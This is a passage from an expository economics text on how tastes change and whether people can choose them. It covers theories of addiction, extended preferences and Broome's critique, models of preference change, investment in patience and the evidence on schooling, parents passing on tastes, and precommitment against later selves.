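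Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, offer a different explanation, in which an addict who foresees everything can still make mistakes. Their decision-maker has a "cold" mode and a "hot" mode. In the cold mode, she considers all the consequences and decides whether to use the drug, try to abstain or enter a clinic for the period. An everyday cue, such as a bar she used to visit, can then set off the hot mode, in which she thinks almost only of the high and takes the drug even if she had decided to abstain. Her preferences are the same in both modes, so taking the drug after deciding to abstain is a mistake by her own standards.

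The more a person has used the drug, the more likely a cue is to trigger the hot mode. Someone who has never used it is immune, but anyone who tries it loses that immunity permanently. In the cold mode, she knows the odds and plans around them, by entering a clinic if they are bad enough. If an attempt to abstain has a constant 5 percent chance of failing each week, she has an 81 percent chance of getting through a month without the drug, but only a 7 percent chance of getting through a year. Real addicts also often stop for a while and then usually relapse.

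Bernheim and Rangel list nine facts about addiction and argue that only their theory explains all of them. They chose the facts themselves, but some are hard for any rival theory to explain. Reminding a recovering addict of the consequences during a craving can stop him from using, although he learns nothing new. Addicts who have been clean for years still go to support groups. Some addicts say they knew, even while taking the drug, that they were making a mistake. But the theory relies on a crude assumption that a person in the hot mode always uses the drug, whatever its price, so prices can affect drug use only through decisions made in the cold mode.

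The theories differ more clearly on how people forecast their own tastes and whether they would pay to put a harmful good out of their own reach.

| | Cuts down before an announced price rise | Forecast of own later use | Pays to lose the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Yes | Right on average | No |
| Myopic habit | No | Too low | No |
| Projection bias | Yes, but too little | Too low while the habit grows | No |
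| Present bias, and aware of it | Yes | Right on average | Yes |
| Present bias, and unaware of it | Yes | Too low | No |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Yes | Right on average | Yes |

The phone users fit none of these rows. They hardly cut down in advance, predicted the habit well but slightly underestimated their total use, and were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the time limits. Allcott and colleagues explain this by combining projection bias with present bias that people are mostly aware of. In their 2026 brief, they define addiction as habit formation together with self-control problems, so Nora, who always carries out her plans, would not count as addicted.

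### What a correct prediction proves

In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), Ole Røgeberg objected to how economists used the theory of rational addiction. They had come to treat it as a possibly true account of why people take drugs, and used it to judge whether drug policies make them better off. That requires a roughly correct account of how addicts choose, which Røgeberg thought the theory lacked. His objection would hold even if every test of future prices had succeeded. He also complained that economists defended the theory's assumptions selectively, with stories made up for the occasion. He suggested that the mathematics hid how weakly the models were tied to real people, and that the stories were persuasive enough that readers did not ask about the connection.

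Gruber and Köszegi's work supports him on the main point. Rational addiction predicts that smokers will respond to a tax before it takes effect, but present-biased smokers would do the same, so an early response can't show that smokers are carrying out the best plan for their lives. This matters for judging whether smokers would welcome the tax, but not for predicting how much it will reduce smoking.

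Hans Olav Melberg and Røgeberg later surveyed economists who had published peer-reviewed work on rational addiction. Most regarded the literature as a success that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning. They also thought the empirical evidence for the theory was weak, and they disagreed about what evidence would confirm it and what it implied for policy. The survey appeared in 2010, before the results from the soap dispensers and the phones. The soap dispenser results are better evidence that people plan their habits than the respondents had, but the phone results give reason to doubt that people plan as thoroughly as the theory assumes.

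## Whether a single ranking can lie behind all of a person's tastes

Nora can plan her smoking because she has one ranking of whole lives, including lives with a strong craving for cigarettes and lives without one. If the opera lectures replaced Ines's utility function, she would need a similar ranking to compare a month lived with one taste to a month lived with another. Some economists have argued that people do have such a ranking, and a few have argued that everyone has the same one.

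### Ranking a life together with its tastes

An ordinary preference ranks situations, such as an evening at the opera and an evening in a restaurant. The economist John Harsanyi, writing from the 1950s to the 1970s, considered preferences that rank each situation together with the tastes and other characteristics of the person in it. One option might be an evening at the opera as someone who loves it, and another a good dinner as someone who finds opera boring. Economists call a ranking of such pairs an extended preference, or a metapreference.

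Harsanyi wanted to compare how well off different people are, which many economists thought impossible. If everybody would rather be Anna in her circumstances than Bert in his, that seems a good reason to call Anna better off. The method only works if people agree in these extended preferences. Kenneth Arrow thought they should, provided the list of goods is long enough to include, for example, both the wine and the drinker's ability to enjoy it.

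Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* applies the idea to one person over time. Its "extended utility function" ranks combinations of goods, personal capital and social capital. The person's ranking of goods alone shifts as the two stocks of capital change, but the extended function stays fixed. If Ines's training is part of such a function, her months with and without it can be compared, because the same function ranks both.

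### Causes of preference and objects of preference

John Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argued that this way of thinking often rests on a mistake. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t:

(t/100) ln c + (1 − t/100) ln e

Someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement scores 3.81 at age 30 and 3.93 at age 60, so getting older seems to be good for her. Now divide the formula by t/100. She scores 12.70 at 30 and 6.55 at 60, and getting older seems to be bad for her. Yet at any given age the two formulas rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. Broome's argument runs as follows:

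1. A utility function stands for a ranking of options, and any renumbering that keeps the order stands for the same ranking.
2. Age determines which ranking of comfort and excitement the person has, so a formula containing age stands for a whole family of rankings, one for each age.
3. We can renumber each ranking in the family separately, so the numbers for one age tell us nothing about how they compare with the numbers for another.
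4. Therefore, even if her utility rises with age in some formula, it doesn't follow that she would rather be older.

Broome accepts that people can have preferences about the causes of their preferences. Most people, for example, have views about getting older. But those views are a further fact about people that the formula leaves out.

Broome found the mistake in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simplified version, a person's utility on the second day is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the glasses of whisky she drinks on each day and b₂ is the loaves of bread she eats on the second. If she has 1 glass and 4 loaves on the second day, raising the first day's whisky from 1 glass to 2 raises her utility from 5 to 6. Dividing the formula by w₁ changes none of her second-day choices, but the same extra glass then lowers her utility from 5 to 3. Yaari had counted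 a plan as better for a person if it raised her utility at one date and lowered it at none, so the early whisky could count as a benefit on his test. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

Harsanyi's argument that everyone shares the same extended preferences fails in the same way, according to Broome. Preferences have causes, such as upbringing and education, and anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences. So one formula, with the causes as variables, can describe everyone's preferences. Harsanyi then included the causes among the things people rank and took the formula to be a ranking that everyone shares. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described this step most plainly when he proposed placing whatever makes two people's preferences differ "within the object of the preferences". Broome accepts that one formula covers everybody, but argues that it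 gives a separate ranking for each set of causes.

He uses himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic on an academic's pay than a financial adviser with an adviser's income and tastes, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he would not value knowledge this way as an adviser, but he does now. He expects an adviser to rank the two lives the other way round, and describing the lives in more detail would not make the two of them agree.

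### How far the objection reaches

Harsanyi and Arrow also argued that if someone took on all of Anna's characteristics, nothing of their own personality would be left, so Anna's life would be exactly as good for that person as it is for Anna. This is true of anyone who imagines the swap, so if people prefer what would be better for them, they must all rank Anna's life and Bert's in the same order.

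Broome agrees with all of this except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. One person's preference can't be what makes Anna's life better than Bert's. If the better life is better for some other reason, people will agree about it only if they are rational and well informed and there is a fact to agree on. He doubts there is such a fact for the academic and the adviser, who give different weights to different goods. He suspects that his opponents take the good life to consist of one thing, such as happiness, which every life contains in some amount. Voorhoeve raises a related doubt in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. He thinks each person should be able, as far as is reasonable, to recognise a public standard of welfare as giving her own weights to the things she wants. The academic and the adviser could hardly both recognise their own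 weights in a single ranking.

Agreement between people matters much less when a person is choosing her own tastes. Ines needs only her own ranking of months and tastes, and Broome's example assumes that the man in it has such a ranking of lives. But his ranking comes from his present values, and would presumably change with them if he became an adviser. So the example supports the claim that a person can rank tastes, but not the claim that she keeps one fixed ranking through every change of taste.

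Becker could also reply that his capital stocks are things a person can rank, as well as causes. Nora chooses between plans that would leave her with different stocks, so her ranking covers the stocks, and we can meaningfully say that she would rather have a smaller one. I think this reply works for a person who plans ahead but not for a myopic one.

Paul, whose restaurant bill gradually rose to $133, chooses only this month's spending. We could add any function of his habit to his utility without changing any of his choices, so his behaviour can't show that the habit is a burden, although it is one in the usual formula. To learn whether it is, economists need people to choose between or rank options that involve different habits, as in the survey that asked Americans to rank whole spending histories.

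### What Bradley's three models can absorb

Bradley examines the broader claim behind Becker's work, that economists can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility and that their tastes are fixed and the same for everyone. He describes three models of how preferences change, which differ in what they hold fixed.

Suppose a dinner tonight is worth 7 units to Ines. A new opera is worth 10 if the cast is good and 2 if it is bad, and she thinks the chances are even. The opera is worth 6 on average, so she prefers dinner.

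In the classical conditioning model, preferences change only because people receive new information. Ines reads a review that she trusts completely and learns that the cast is good. The opera is now worth 10 to her, so she goes. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, this way of updating is appropriate when a person becomes certain of something and her beliefs conditional on it do not change. The model also covers the toothpaste buyer who stops believing in fluoride.

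The Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows prior beliefs to change. Ines might hear a few bars of a rehearsal through a door. She learns nothing for certain and her desires stay the same, but she now puts the chance of a good cast at 75 percent, which makes the opera worth 8.

Only the generalised conditioning model lets fundamental desires change too. Suppose the lectures make a good performance worth 12 to Ines and a bad one worth 4. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the opera is again worth 8 to her, and she goes. Someone who saw only that she went could not tell whether her beliefs or her desires had changed. To find out, they could offer her a choice between a performance she knows to be good and something else worth 11 to her. She would choose the opera only if her desires had changed.

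Becker's claim holds under the first two models and fails if the third is needed. Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Where do preferences come from?* that information alone can't account for every change in preferences. If it did, a person would need to have given some probability in advance to everything she later came to care about, and she would never need to protect herself from her own later choices. Yet an alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he will find the wine tempting once inside.

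Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's generalised Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. The model also doesn't explain how a person would decide whether to acquire a new desire. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats changing one's preferences as making up one's mind, not as a mechanical result of desires plus information. To make up her mind about a new taste, Ines would still have to compare it with the one she has.

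### Why choices under one taste don't fix its level

The table gives Ines's total utility for two ways of spending her $200, first with her present taste and then with the taste the lectures would give her.

| | Present taste | Opera lover's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Three dinners, one opera night | 26 | 31 |
| Two dinners, two opera nights | 25 | 33 |

She buys three dinners with her present taste and two as an opera lover. If she chooses the taste whose best month has the higher number, she compares 26 with 33 and becomes an opera lover. We can now add 10 to every number in the column for her present taste.

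| | Present taste | Opera lover's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Three dinners, one opera night | 36 | 31 |
| Two dinners, two opera nights | 35 | 33 |

She still buys three dinners with her present taste and two as an opera lover. But she now keeps her present taste, because 36 is more than 33.

An economist could not work out which table is right by observing more of Ines's choices under each taste. Choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of differences in utility, but adding a constant to every utility or changing the unit of measurement would not change those choices. The same is true of choices over time.

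Treating preferences as real states of mind, as Strohmaier and Messerli do in *Preference Change*, does not help much either. Many economists instead use the word as shorthand for behaviour. But Strohmaier and Messerli still take a preference to be a comparison between two options, and a collection of comparisons made with one taste contains no overall level to compare with another taste's.

Choices between tastes provide the missing evidence. Suppose Ines would sit through the lectures as long as she lost no more than 6.3 units this month by doing so. If β is 0.9 and she judges next month by the taste she will have then, becoming an opera lover must be worth 7 units next month, which fits the first table and rules out the second. If she refuses the lectures even when she would lose nothing by attending, she may rate life as an opera lover lower, as in the second table, or she may be judging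 by her present taste. We can't tell which from one refusal.

An economist who infers the levels from one choice of taste has not explained that choice, but can use the levels to predict others. Suppose Ines would give up at most 7 of next month's units for a love of opera and at most 11 for a love of chess. Offered a love of opera for free or a love of chess for 3 units, she should take chess, which leaves her 8 ahead instead of 7. If chess took 5 units, she should take opera. If she chose otherwise in either case, no single set of levels would fit her choices.

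### Preferences built from properties

A ranking over tastes would be easier to detect if we knew what tastes consist of. Dietrich and List assume that people rank options by their properties and attend to only some of these at a time. After an attack of gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that decision analysts have long described options as bundles of attributes. In Dietrich and List's model, the set of properties a person cares about can change, but a fixed "weighing relation" ranks the possible combinations of properties.

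Their example is a choice between four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Suppose the weighing relation puts sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. Someone who cares about both properties ranks the four cakes in that order. If she cares only about sweetness, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers both to the others. One fixed relation produces a different ranking of the cakes for each set of properties she might care about.

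Such a relation exists if the possible sets of properties are varied enough and the person meets two conditions. She must be indifferent between options that don't differ in any property she cares about. And when she starts to care about a new property, her ranking of two options that both lack it must stay the same. If we also assume that nobody attends to more than three properties at once, the model implies that people can sort options into at most eight grades, so someone who ranked nine options with no ties would refute it.

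Broome's warning applies to the weighing relation, which looks like a ranking of tastes. If "sweet and healthy" ranks above "sweet only", someone who cares about both properties prefers a sweet, healthy cake to one that is only sweet, but it doesn't follow that she would rather care about health than not.

### When changes of taste reveal a ranking

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, try to infer the ranking from how a person's tastes change. They suppose that an economist observes her choices in several periods and knows the attributes of every option. An attribute is relevant in a period if it affects her choices then. Their main example is an employer who ranks job candidates by education, experience and gender.

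They impose two conditions. The first is that the employer's ranking changes only when some attribute becomes relevant or stops being relevant. If she stops caring about gender, she must be indifferent between any two candidates who differ only in gender, with no exception for a particular job. The second is that she doesn't go back on a change unless something else has changed too. Suppose she used to choose by gender alone and now chooses by experience alone. She has evidently reconsidered both attributes, and could instead have kept gender, used both or used neither. She may not adopt any of those later unless she also changes her mind about education, for instance by dropping experience and choosing by education alone.

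Boissonnet and colleagues prove that a person's choices meet both conditions exactly when two fixed rankings can explain them. One ranks combinations of attributes and explains her choices within each period. The other, a metapreference, ranks sets of relevant attributes and explains how she moves from one set to the next. At each step she picks the best set she can reach by reconsidering the attributes she has become aware of. Without that limit she would go straight to her favourite set and stay there.

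The metapreference is only an order, so the economist doesn't need to know how much better one taste is than another. The economist can also learn from failures of the conditions. If the person's ranking changes while the relevant attributes stay the same, the economist has probably missed an attribute, or the person's underlying ranking of attributes has shifted. If she goes back and forth between gender and experience while nothing else changes, no ranking of tastes explains the switching. Boissonnet and colleagues give nudges, conformism and random changes as examples of changes that people don't make deliberately.

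The test needs at least three periods because it looks for a change that is later reversed. It also depends on the list of attributes. If the employer starts to consider gender again because of an affirmative action policy, an economist can treat the policy as a new attribute, and the reversal is no longer a violation. Boissonnet and colleagues therefore want researchers to settle the list before they see the choices. Even with a fixed list, people may change their choices because they are finding out what they like. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel model people who become consistent with practice. Several experiments have found this pattern, though the evidence is mixed.

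In one version of the model, a person comes to care about whichever attributes give her best available option the highest value. Two voters with the same underlying preferences can then vote for different candidates because they learn about them in a different order. Suppose a politician, Rob, has convictions worth 16 to a voter who cares about convictions, and is corrupt, which takes away 10 for a voter who cares about honesty. His rival Dana has convictions worth 9 and honesty worth 1. The first voter hears the candidates debate, starts to care about convictions and favours Rob at 16. When she learns of his corruption she ignores it, because if she cared about honesty too, her best candidate would be Dana at only 10. The second voter hears about the corruption first. She starts to care about honesty because that makes Dana worth 1 to her instead of 0. After the debate she cares about convictions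 too and votes for Dana, who is now worth 10 to her, while Rob is worth 6.

The problem of levels returns here. Adding 10 to every total that takes honesty into account still leaves Dana ahead of Rob, 20 to 16, when both attributes count. But the first voter would now gain by caring about honesty, since 20 is more than 16. A third candidate, with no record of honesty or corruption and convictions worth 8, would rule out this change. His total is 8 whether or not honesty counts. When it does count, he originally ranks between Dana and Rob, so adding 10 to only their totals would wrongly put Rob ahead of him. Options with the same value under two tastes can therefore help to put both tastes on one scale.

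The person in this model changes her tastes deliberately but does not foresee that she may change them again, whereas people in the theory of chosen worldviews anticipate their later outlook.

### Tastes that respond to choices and tastes that drift

Before asking whether a person chose a taste, an economist might want to know whether that person's behaviour affected it at all. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, compares two explanations of why past choices help to predict later ones. In the standard account, dynamic random utility, tastes change for reasons outside the model, so past choices are evidence of a person's tastes but don't affect them. In Pramanik's alternative, past choices also change how tastes develop.

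He proves that this feedback can create patterns in people's choices that no model of drifting tastes can reproduce. The two accounts fit the same behaviour only when the feedback does not affect what people choose, either immediately or later. In principle, an economist with enough data on choices could therefore distinguish tastes that respond to behaviour from tastes that drift.

Unusually, the feedback runs through the distribution of tastes that an observer would infer from past behaviour. Pramanik's example is a financial market in which investors watch total trading, form a view of the market's mood and become more or less willing to take risks. None of them sets out to change their attitude to risk. Finding this pattern in Ines's choices would show that going to the opera had changed her taste for it, but not that she went in order to change it, since she might have gone only because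 a friend had a spare ticket.

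## Investing in patience and other traits

Nora's impatience strongly affects whether she smokes, and in the theory of rational addiction she can't change it. Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, let people change how patient they are. They thought that people discount the future partly because it is hard to imagine, and that people can spend time and money making it more vivid, for example through schooling. In a passage quoted by Kunt Šimunović (2024) in *Education increases patience*, they argue that lessons show children what adult life is like and train them to think through possible situations, which makes them better at "reducing the remoteness of future pleasures".

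### What patience costs and who should buy it

In this section, S stands for spending on patience instead of consumption capital. The discount factor β(S) rises with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. A person chooses S and her consumption to maximise

u(c₀) + β(S)·u(c₁) + β(S)²·u(c₂) + …

and pays for S out of the same wealth as her consumption. An extra dollar spent on patience raises the weight on every later period, so at the best level of S

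β′(S) × [u(c₁) + 2β(S)·u(c₂) + 3β(S)²·u(c₃) + …] = u′(c₀)

where β′(S) is the amount by which the extra dollar raises β. The left side is the value that the dollar adds to her future. The right side is the utility she would have got by consuming it today.

Wealth affects both sides, because a rich person has more future utility for β to multiply and loses less utility by giving up the dollar. A longer life adds terms to the left side. The table shows the effect of a course that costs 10 and raises β from 0.5 to 0.8. Utility is the square root of consumption, income is the same in every period, and nobody can save or borrow.

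| | Total utility without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Income 16, two periods | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Income 100, two periods | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Income 400, two periods | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Income 100, three periods | 17.5 | 23.9 |

Anything that lowers future utility reduces the benefit of investing in patience. If someone with an income of 100 expects an illness to halve her utility in the second of two periods, the gain from the course drops from 2.5 to 1.0. Harmful addictions also lower future utility, so they give people a reason to stay impatient. Becker and Murphy's theory omits this effect because its σ is fixed.

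Becker and Mulligan claimed that most of the evidence on consumption, saving and inequality fits their model. For example, inequality in financial assets grows as a generation ages, which would happen if wealth made people patient and patience made them save. Schumacher (2006), in *On Optimality, Endogenous Discounting and Wealth Accumulation*, adds estimates that poor American households discount the future by up to five percentage points a year more than rich ones. Neither fact shows that wealth causes patience, because even if each person's patience were fixed from birth, patient people would save more and the wealth gap would widen with age.

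### Which β judges the purchase

In the table above, the two-period person with an income of 100 gains from the course, but only because each of her two possible lives is valued using the β she would have in it.

| | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Each life judged by its own β | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Both judged by the old β, 0.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| Both judged by the new β, 0.8 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
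| Each judged by its own β, with 12 subtracted from utility in each period | −3.0 | −4.1 |

She loses if we value both lives at her old β, because the course takes 10 units of her consumption now and adds none later. She also loses if we value both at 0.8, so once she is patient she would rather have been patient without giving up that consumption. Her whole gain comes from multiplying the same future consumption by a larger β.

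In the last row, subtracting 12 makes future utility negative, so putting more weight on it lowers the total. In this example the course is worth taking only if utility in the second period is above about 1.7. Her choices between amounts of consumption can't reveal whether it is, just as Ines's choices couldn't determine the levels of her two tastes. This is a practical problem because some of the functions economists use most often to describe attitudes to risk, such as −1/c, are negative at every level of consumption, and someone with such a function would never invest in patience.

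One possible fix is to make the weights on the two periods add up to one by dividing each total by 1 + β, which leaves her choices between consumption plans at any given β unchanged. The course then lowers her score from 10 to 9.7, and subtracting 12 from utility no longer affects the comparison. But this formula also makes an assumption about patience, that it benefits only people whose future will be better than their present. With an income of 100 now and 400 later, the course would raise her score from 13.3 to 14.2. Her choices between consumption plans give us no reason to prefer either this formula or Becker and Mulligan's.

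Jon Elster objected that someone who wants to be motivated by the distant future is already motivated by it. The example partly supports him, because the buyer sees a benefit only if she uses a β of 0.8, and her β is 0.5 when she pays. A defender could reply that the course corrects a mistake, because she has always cared about next period at 0.8 and undervalued it only because she pictured it badly. On this reading, the course is worthless if it changes only how she feels about a fixed income, as the third row shows, but it is worth paying for if she can act on the correction. If she had 200 to divide freely between the periods, with no interest, she would mistakenly consume 160 at once without the course, and correcting the error would be worth up to about 9.

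*Theorizing about patience formation* (Skog 2001) defines a person as patient to the extent that future consequences motivate her actions. By that definition, a clear picture of old age makes her patient only if it affects what she does.

Schumacher ran into the problem of levels while studying economic growth. In his model, the rate of time preference σ falls as wealth k rises, and the economy settles where the return on capital equals

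σ(k) + [σ′(k)/σ(k)] × u(c)/u′(c)

With a fixed σ, the second term is zero, and people save until the return on capital falls to σ. Because σ′ is negative, positive utility makes the second term negative, so people save more than they otherwise would and become more patient as they grow richer. With negative utility, the second term is positive, and people save less because wealth would make them care more about a future that counts as bad. Schumacher finds this implausible and assumes positive utility. The usual mathematical conditions that guarantee a best plan require negative utility, so he has to show by other means that one exists.

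Later theorists have replaced the money with mental effort. In their models, a person makes an effort to imagine being her future self, and tries harder when more is at stake. If giving the future a weight of D takes 10D² units of effort, she picks a weight of 0.5 for a future reward worth 10 and 0.8 for one worth 16. This would explain why people are more patient about large sums than small ones, which a single β cannot explain.

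### Does schooling make people patient?

Economists can test whether schooling raises β without settling which β should be used to judge welfare. Because patient children stay in school longer, comparing graduates with dropouts doesn't isolate the effect of schooling, so researchers have looked for cases in which something other than patience determined who received the lessons.

In 1997 Turkey raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight and began a building programme that eventually added about 63,000 classrooms. Kunt Šimunović used people's ages and the number of classrooms in their birth regions to isolate the schooling that the reform caused. In a 2015 survey, people chose five times between 200 lira in a year and a smaller sum now, from 190 down to 90 lira. Among the 1,391 respondents she analysed, aged 20 to 37, extra schooling made people choose the larger, later sum more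 often. It did not make them describe themselves as more patient, and the correlation between their choices and their self-descriptions was only 0.10. Kunt Šimunović trusts the choices more, because they vary with income and employment much as they do in experiments with real money. Schooling may also simply make people better at calculations involving money and dates.

Perez-Arce (2017), in *The effect of education on time preferences*, studied a public college in Mexico City that admits students by lottery. Almost two years after the draw, applicants who had received more education because of the lottery were more patient on average, again in hypothetical choices.

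Other results are less encouraging. *Schooling and Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that an extra year of compulsory schooling in Australia or Germany raised people's self-control, though its estimates are imprecise and self-control is not the same as β. *Toward an Understanding of the Development of Time Preferences* reports a field experiment with more than 1,200 children aged 3 to 12. Older children were more patient than younger ones, but assigning children to an early schooling programme had no significant effect on their patience.

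*Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2022) is the best summary of attempts to teach patience. It pools nine randomised trials that measured patience with real payments. The courses lasted between 1 and 16 hours and mostly taught money management. On average they reduced impatience by 0.081 standard deviations, a small effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results differed widely between trials, and most of the variation was associated with participants' age. The largest effect came from a 16-hour programme in Turkish elementary schools, where children were still more patient almost three years later. An 8-hour course for German 16-year-olds had no effect on their patience.

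Kaiser and colleagues then ran their own trial in 108 villages in western Uganda, with 1,217 people aged 16 to 82. Half of the villages received a day of financial training that stressed the benefits of waiting. Fifteen months later, adults in those villages were no more patient than adults in the other villages, but young people were substantially more patient.

So β(S) probably rises with schooling, mainly when people are young. The studies don't show that anyone seeks out lessons to become patient, because a law, a lottery or a researcher determined who got them.

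### Attitudes to risk that markets create

People may also acquire traits from the economy they live in, without investing in them. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (Palacios-Huerta and Santos, 2004) models an economy in which people can't insure against every risk, and their aversion to risk depends on the market and non-market risks they have faced. Their attitudes to risk in turn affect prices and trade.

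For example, a farmer's harvest might be equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. If her utility is the logarithm of her income, she would pay up to 13.4 for insurance that guarantees her the average of 100. If it is the square root, she is less averse to risk and would pay only 6.7. Suppose that years of bad harvests give people logarithmic utility and years of safety give them square-root utility. When an insurer arrives and charges 10, the farmer buys. After some safe years she no longer thinks the policy is worth 10 and drops it, and then bad harvests make her cautious again. If a government is deciding whether to subsidise the insurance, the value it finds will depend on whether officials ask her before or after she has had it.

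Some evidence supports the assumption. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel reported in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks. But those people may have become more pessimistic about shares without becoming more afraid of risk.

### Parents who shape their children's tastes

Lessons seem to change people most in childhood, when parents usually choose them. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) assumes that parents want to pass on their own tastes, a motive known in the paper as imperfect empathy. Parents care about the life their child will lead, but they judge it by their own utility function instead of the child's.

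Suppose every adult in a town has $200 a month to spend and either Ines's present taste or the opera lover's. Judging by her own taste, Ines loses 1 unit a month if her child comes to love opera (25 instead of 26). An opera-loving parent, also judging by their own taste, loses 2 units a month if their child doesn't (31 instead of 33).

A parent who makes an effort τ passes on their taste directly with probability τ. Otherwise the child copies an adult picked at random from the town. If q is the share of opera lovers, the child of an opera lover becomes one too with probability

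τ + (1 − τ)q

The parent's effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied someone with the other taste, and for an opera lover's child the probability of that is 1 − q. Let the effort cost 2τ². An opera lover's best choice is then τ = (1 − q)/2, and a parent like Ines chooses q/4. When a fifth of the adults love opera, opera lovers make an effort of 0.4 and the others 0.05, and the share of opera lovers rises to about 26 percent in the next generation. It keeps rising until it reaches two-thirds, where both kinds of parent make the same effort and the share stops changing. Neither taste dies out, because parents make more effort as their taste becomes rarer.

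Under perfect empathy, parents judge the child's life by the tastes the child will have. Each month will be worth 33 to a child who loves opera and 26 to a child like Ines, so every parent in the town wants an opera lover. In a shorter paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that perfect empathy leads everyone to the same preferences, whereas imperfect empathy can preserve a mixture. They count the work of Stigler and Becker, and of Becker and Mulligan, as models of perfect empathy. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, also find that perfect empathy leads to a single taste, but which one depends on the society's history and on what people expect.

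These parents must choose between the present standard and the later one, as Ines did with her own lectures, but here the later tastes belong to someone else. Under imperfect empathy, each parent compares two lives using one function, so the problem of levels does not arise. It does arise under perfect empathy, which requires comparing numbers from two functions.

Parents may also have selfish reasons, rather than either kind of empathy, for wanting patient children. In Puhakka, Bhattacharya and Barnett's *Patience Cycles*, such parents spend resources on making their children patient. More patient children find education more worthwhile and so spend more on their own schooling.

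In Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti's 2017 model, parents judge a child's life partly as the child sees it and partly as they see it themselves. They can shape what the child wants, forbid certain choices, or leave the child alone. Shaping the child's wants is more attractive where careers reward effort and patience and where children do well by choosing their own occupation. In an earlier paper, Doepke and Zilibotti used parents' investment in patience to explain the rise of the middle class in the Industrial Revolution. Craftsmen and merchants, whose incomes rose with skill and experience, had good reason to bring up patient children, while landowners living on rents did not.

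If the two functions shared a scale and Ines weighted her own taste and her child's equally, she would value an opera-loving child's month at 29, the average of 25 and 33, and would pay for the child's opera lectures. She would try to pass on her own taste only if she gave it more than seven-eighths of the weight.

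## Guarding present tastes against later ones

A parent like Ines, who tries to keep her child from loving opera, judges the child's life by her own tastes. People can also judge their own future lives by their present tastes. If they expect those tastes to change, they have a reason to restrain their later selves.

### Binding oneself or planning around oneself

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person would keep to the plan that seems best today for spending a fixed stock of wealth over her life, if nothing unexpected happened. She would do so reliably only if she discounted the future at a constant rate, because only then does the relative importance of any two future dates stay the same as they come closer. Strotz called this the harmony case.

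A present-biased person may not follow her own plan. Suppose she has $100 to spend over three years and earns no interest. Her utility each year is the square root of what she spends, and she gives every future year half the weight of the current one (φ = 0.5). Her best plan today is to spend about $66.70 this year and $16.70 in each of the next two. But next year she will give the third year only half the weight of the second, so she will spend about $26.70 and leave $6.70 for the third.

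Strotz thought that if she sees this coming, she can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. She could put the last $16.70 in an account that she can't open early. By her present tastes, this lock is worth up to $3.30 of her $100. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

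The other response is consistent planning, in which she rejects every plan that she won't carry out and chooses the best of the rest. She knows that next year, without a lock, she will spend four-fifths of whatever is left. That makes saving less worthwhile to her today, so she spends $69 this year instead of $66.70. If her utility function curved more sharply, foresight would make her save more instead. Strotz compared the problem to that of an eldest brother who controls a family estate and knows that the next head of the family will divide it differently. The brother can tie up the estate in a trust, or be especially generous to his favourites while he still can.

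Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. He supposed that most people are born with something like present bias and that their parents teach them to plan at a constant rate. For some people, these lessons change the tastes themselves, so they no longer need to bind themselves. Others keep their original tastes but learn to behave consistently, with occasional splurges and binges.

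### The potential addict

Strotz's spender values goods in the same way throughout. Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, returns to an example he first published in 1976, in which a person really does come to want something different. Theo, a teenager, is deciding whether to start smoking. If he doesn't start, the matter ends there. If he does, he will face a second decision in a few years, whether to stop or to smoke for life. These are his utilities, with made-up numbers:

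| | By his tastes now | By his tastes once he smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke for a few years, then stop | 10 | 3 |
| Never start | 6 | – |
| Smoke for life | 0 | 8 |

If Theo is naive, he starts smoking and plans to stop. When the time comes, he compares 8 with 3 and carries on, so he ends up with the outcome he originally ranked last. If he is sophisticated, he works backwards. He sees that he would not stop at the second decision, so his choice now is between 6 and 0, and he never starts. This is Strotz's consistent planning applied to a change of taste.

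The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third possibility in 1990, which he called resolute choice. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a resolute person lets the first evaluation settle the later one. Theo starts smoking and resolves to stop. He then stops because he resolved to, even though by then he would rather continue, and so gets the full 10.

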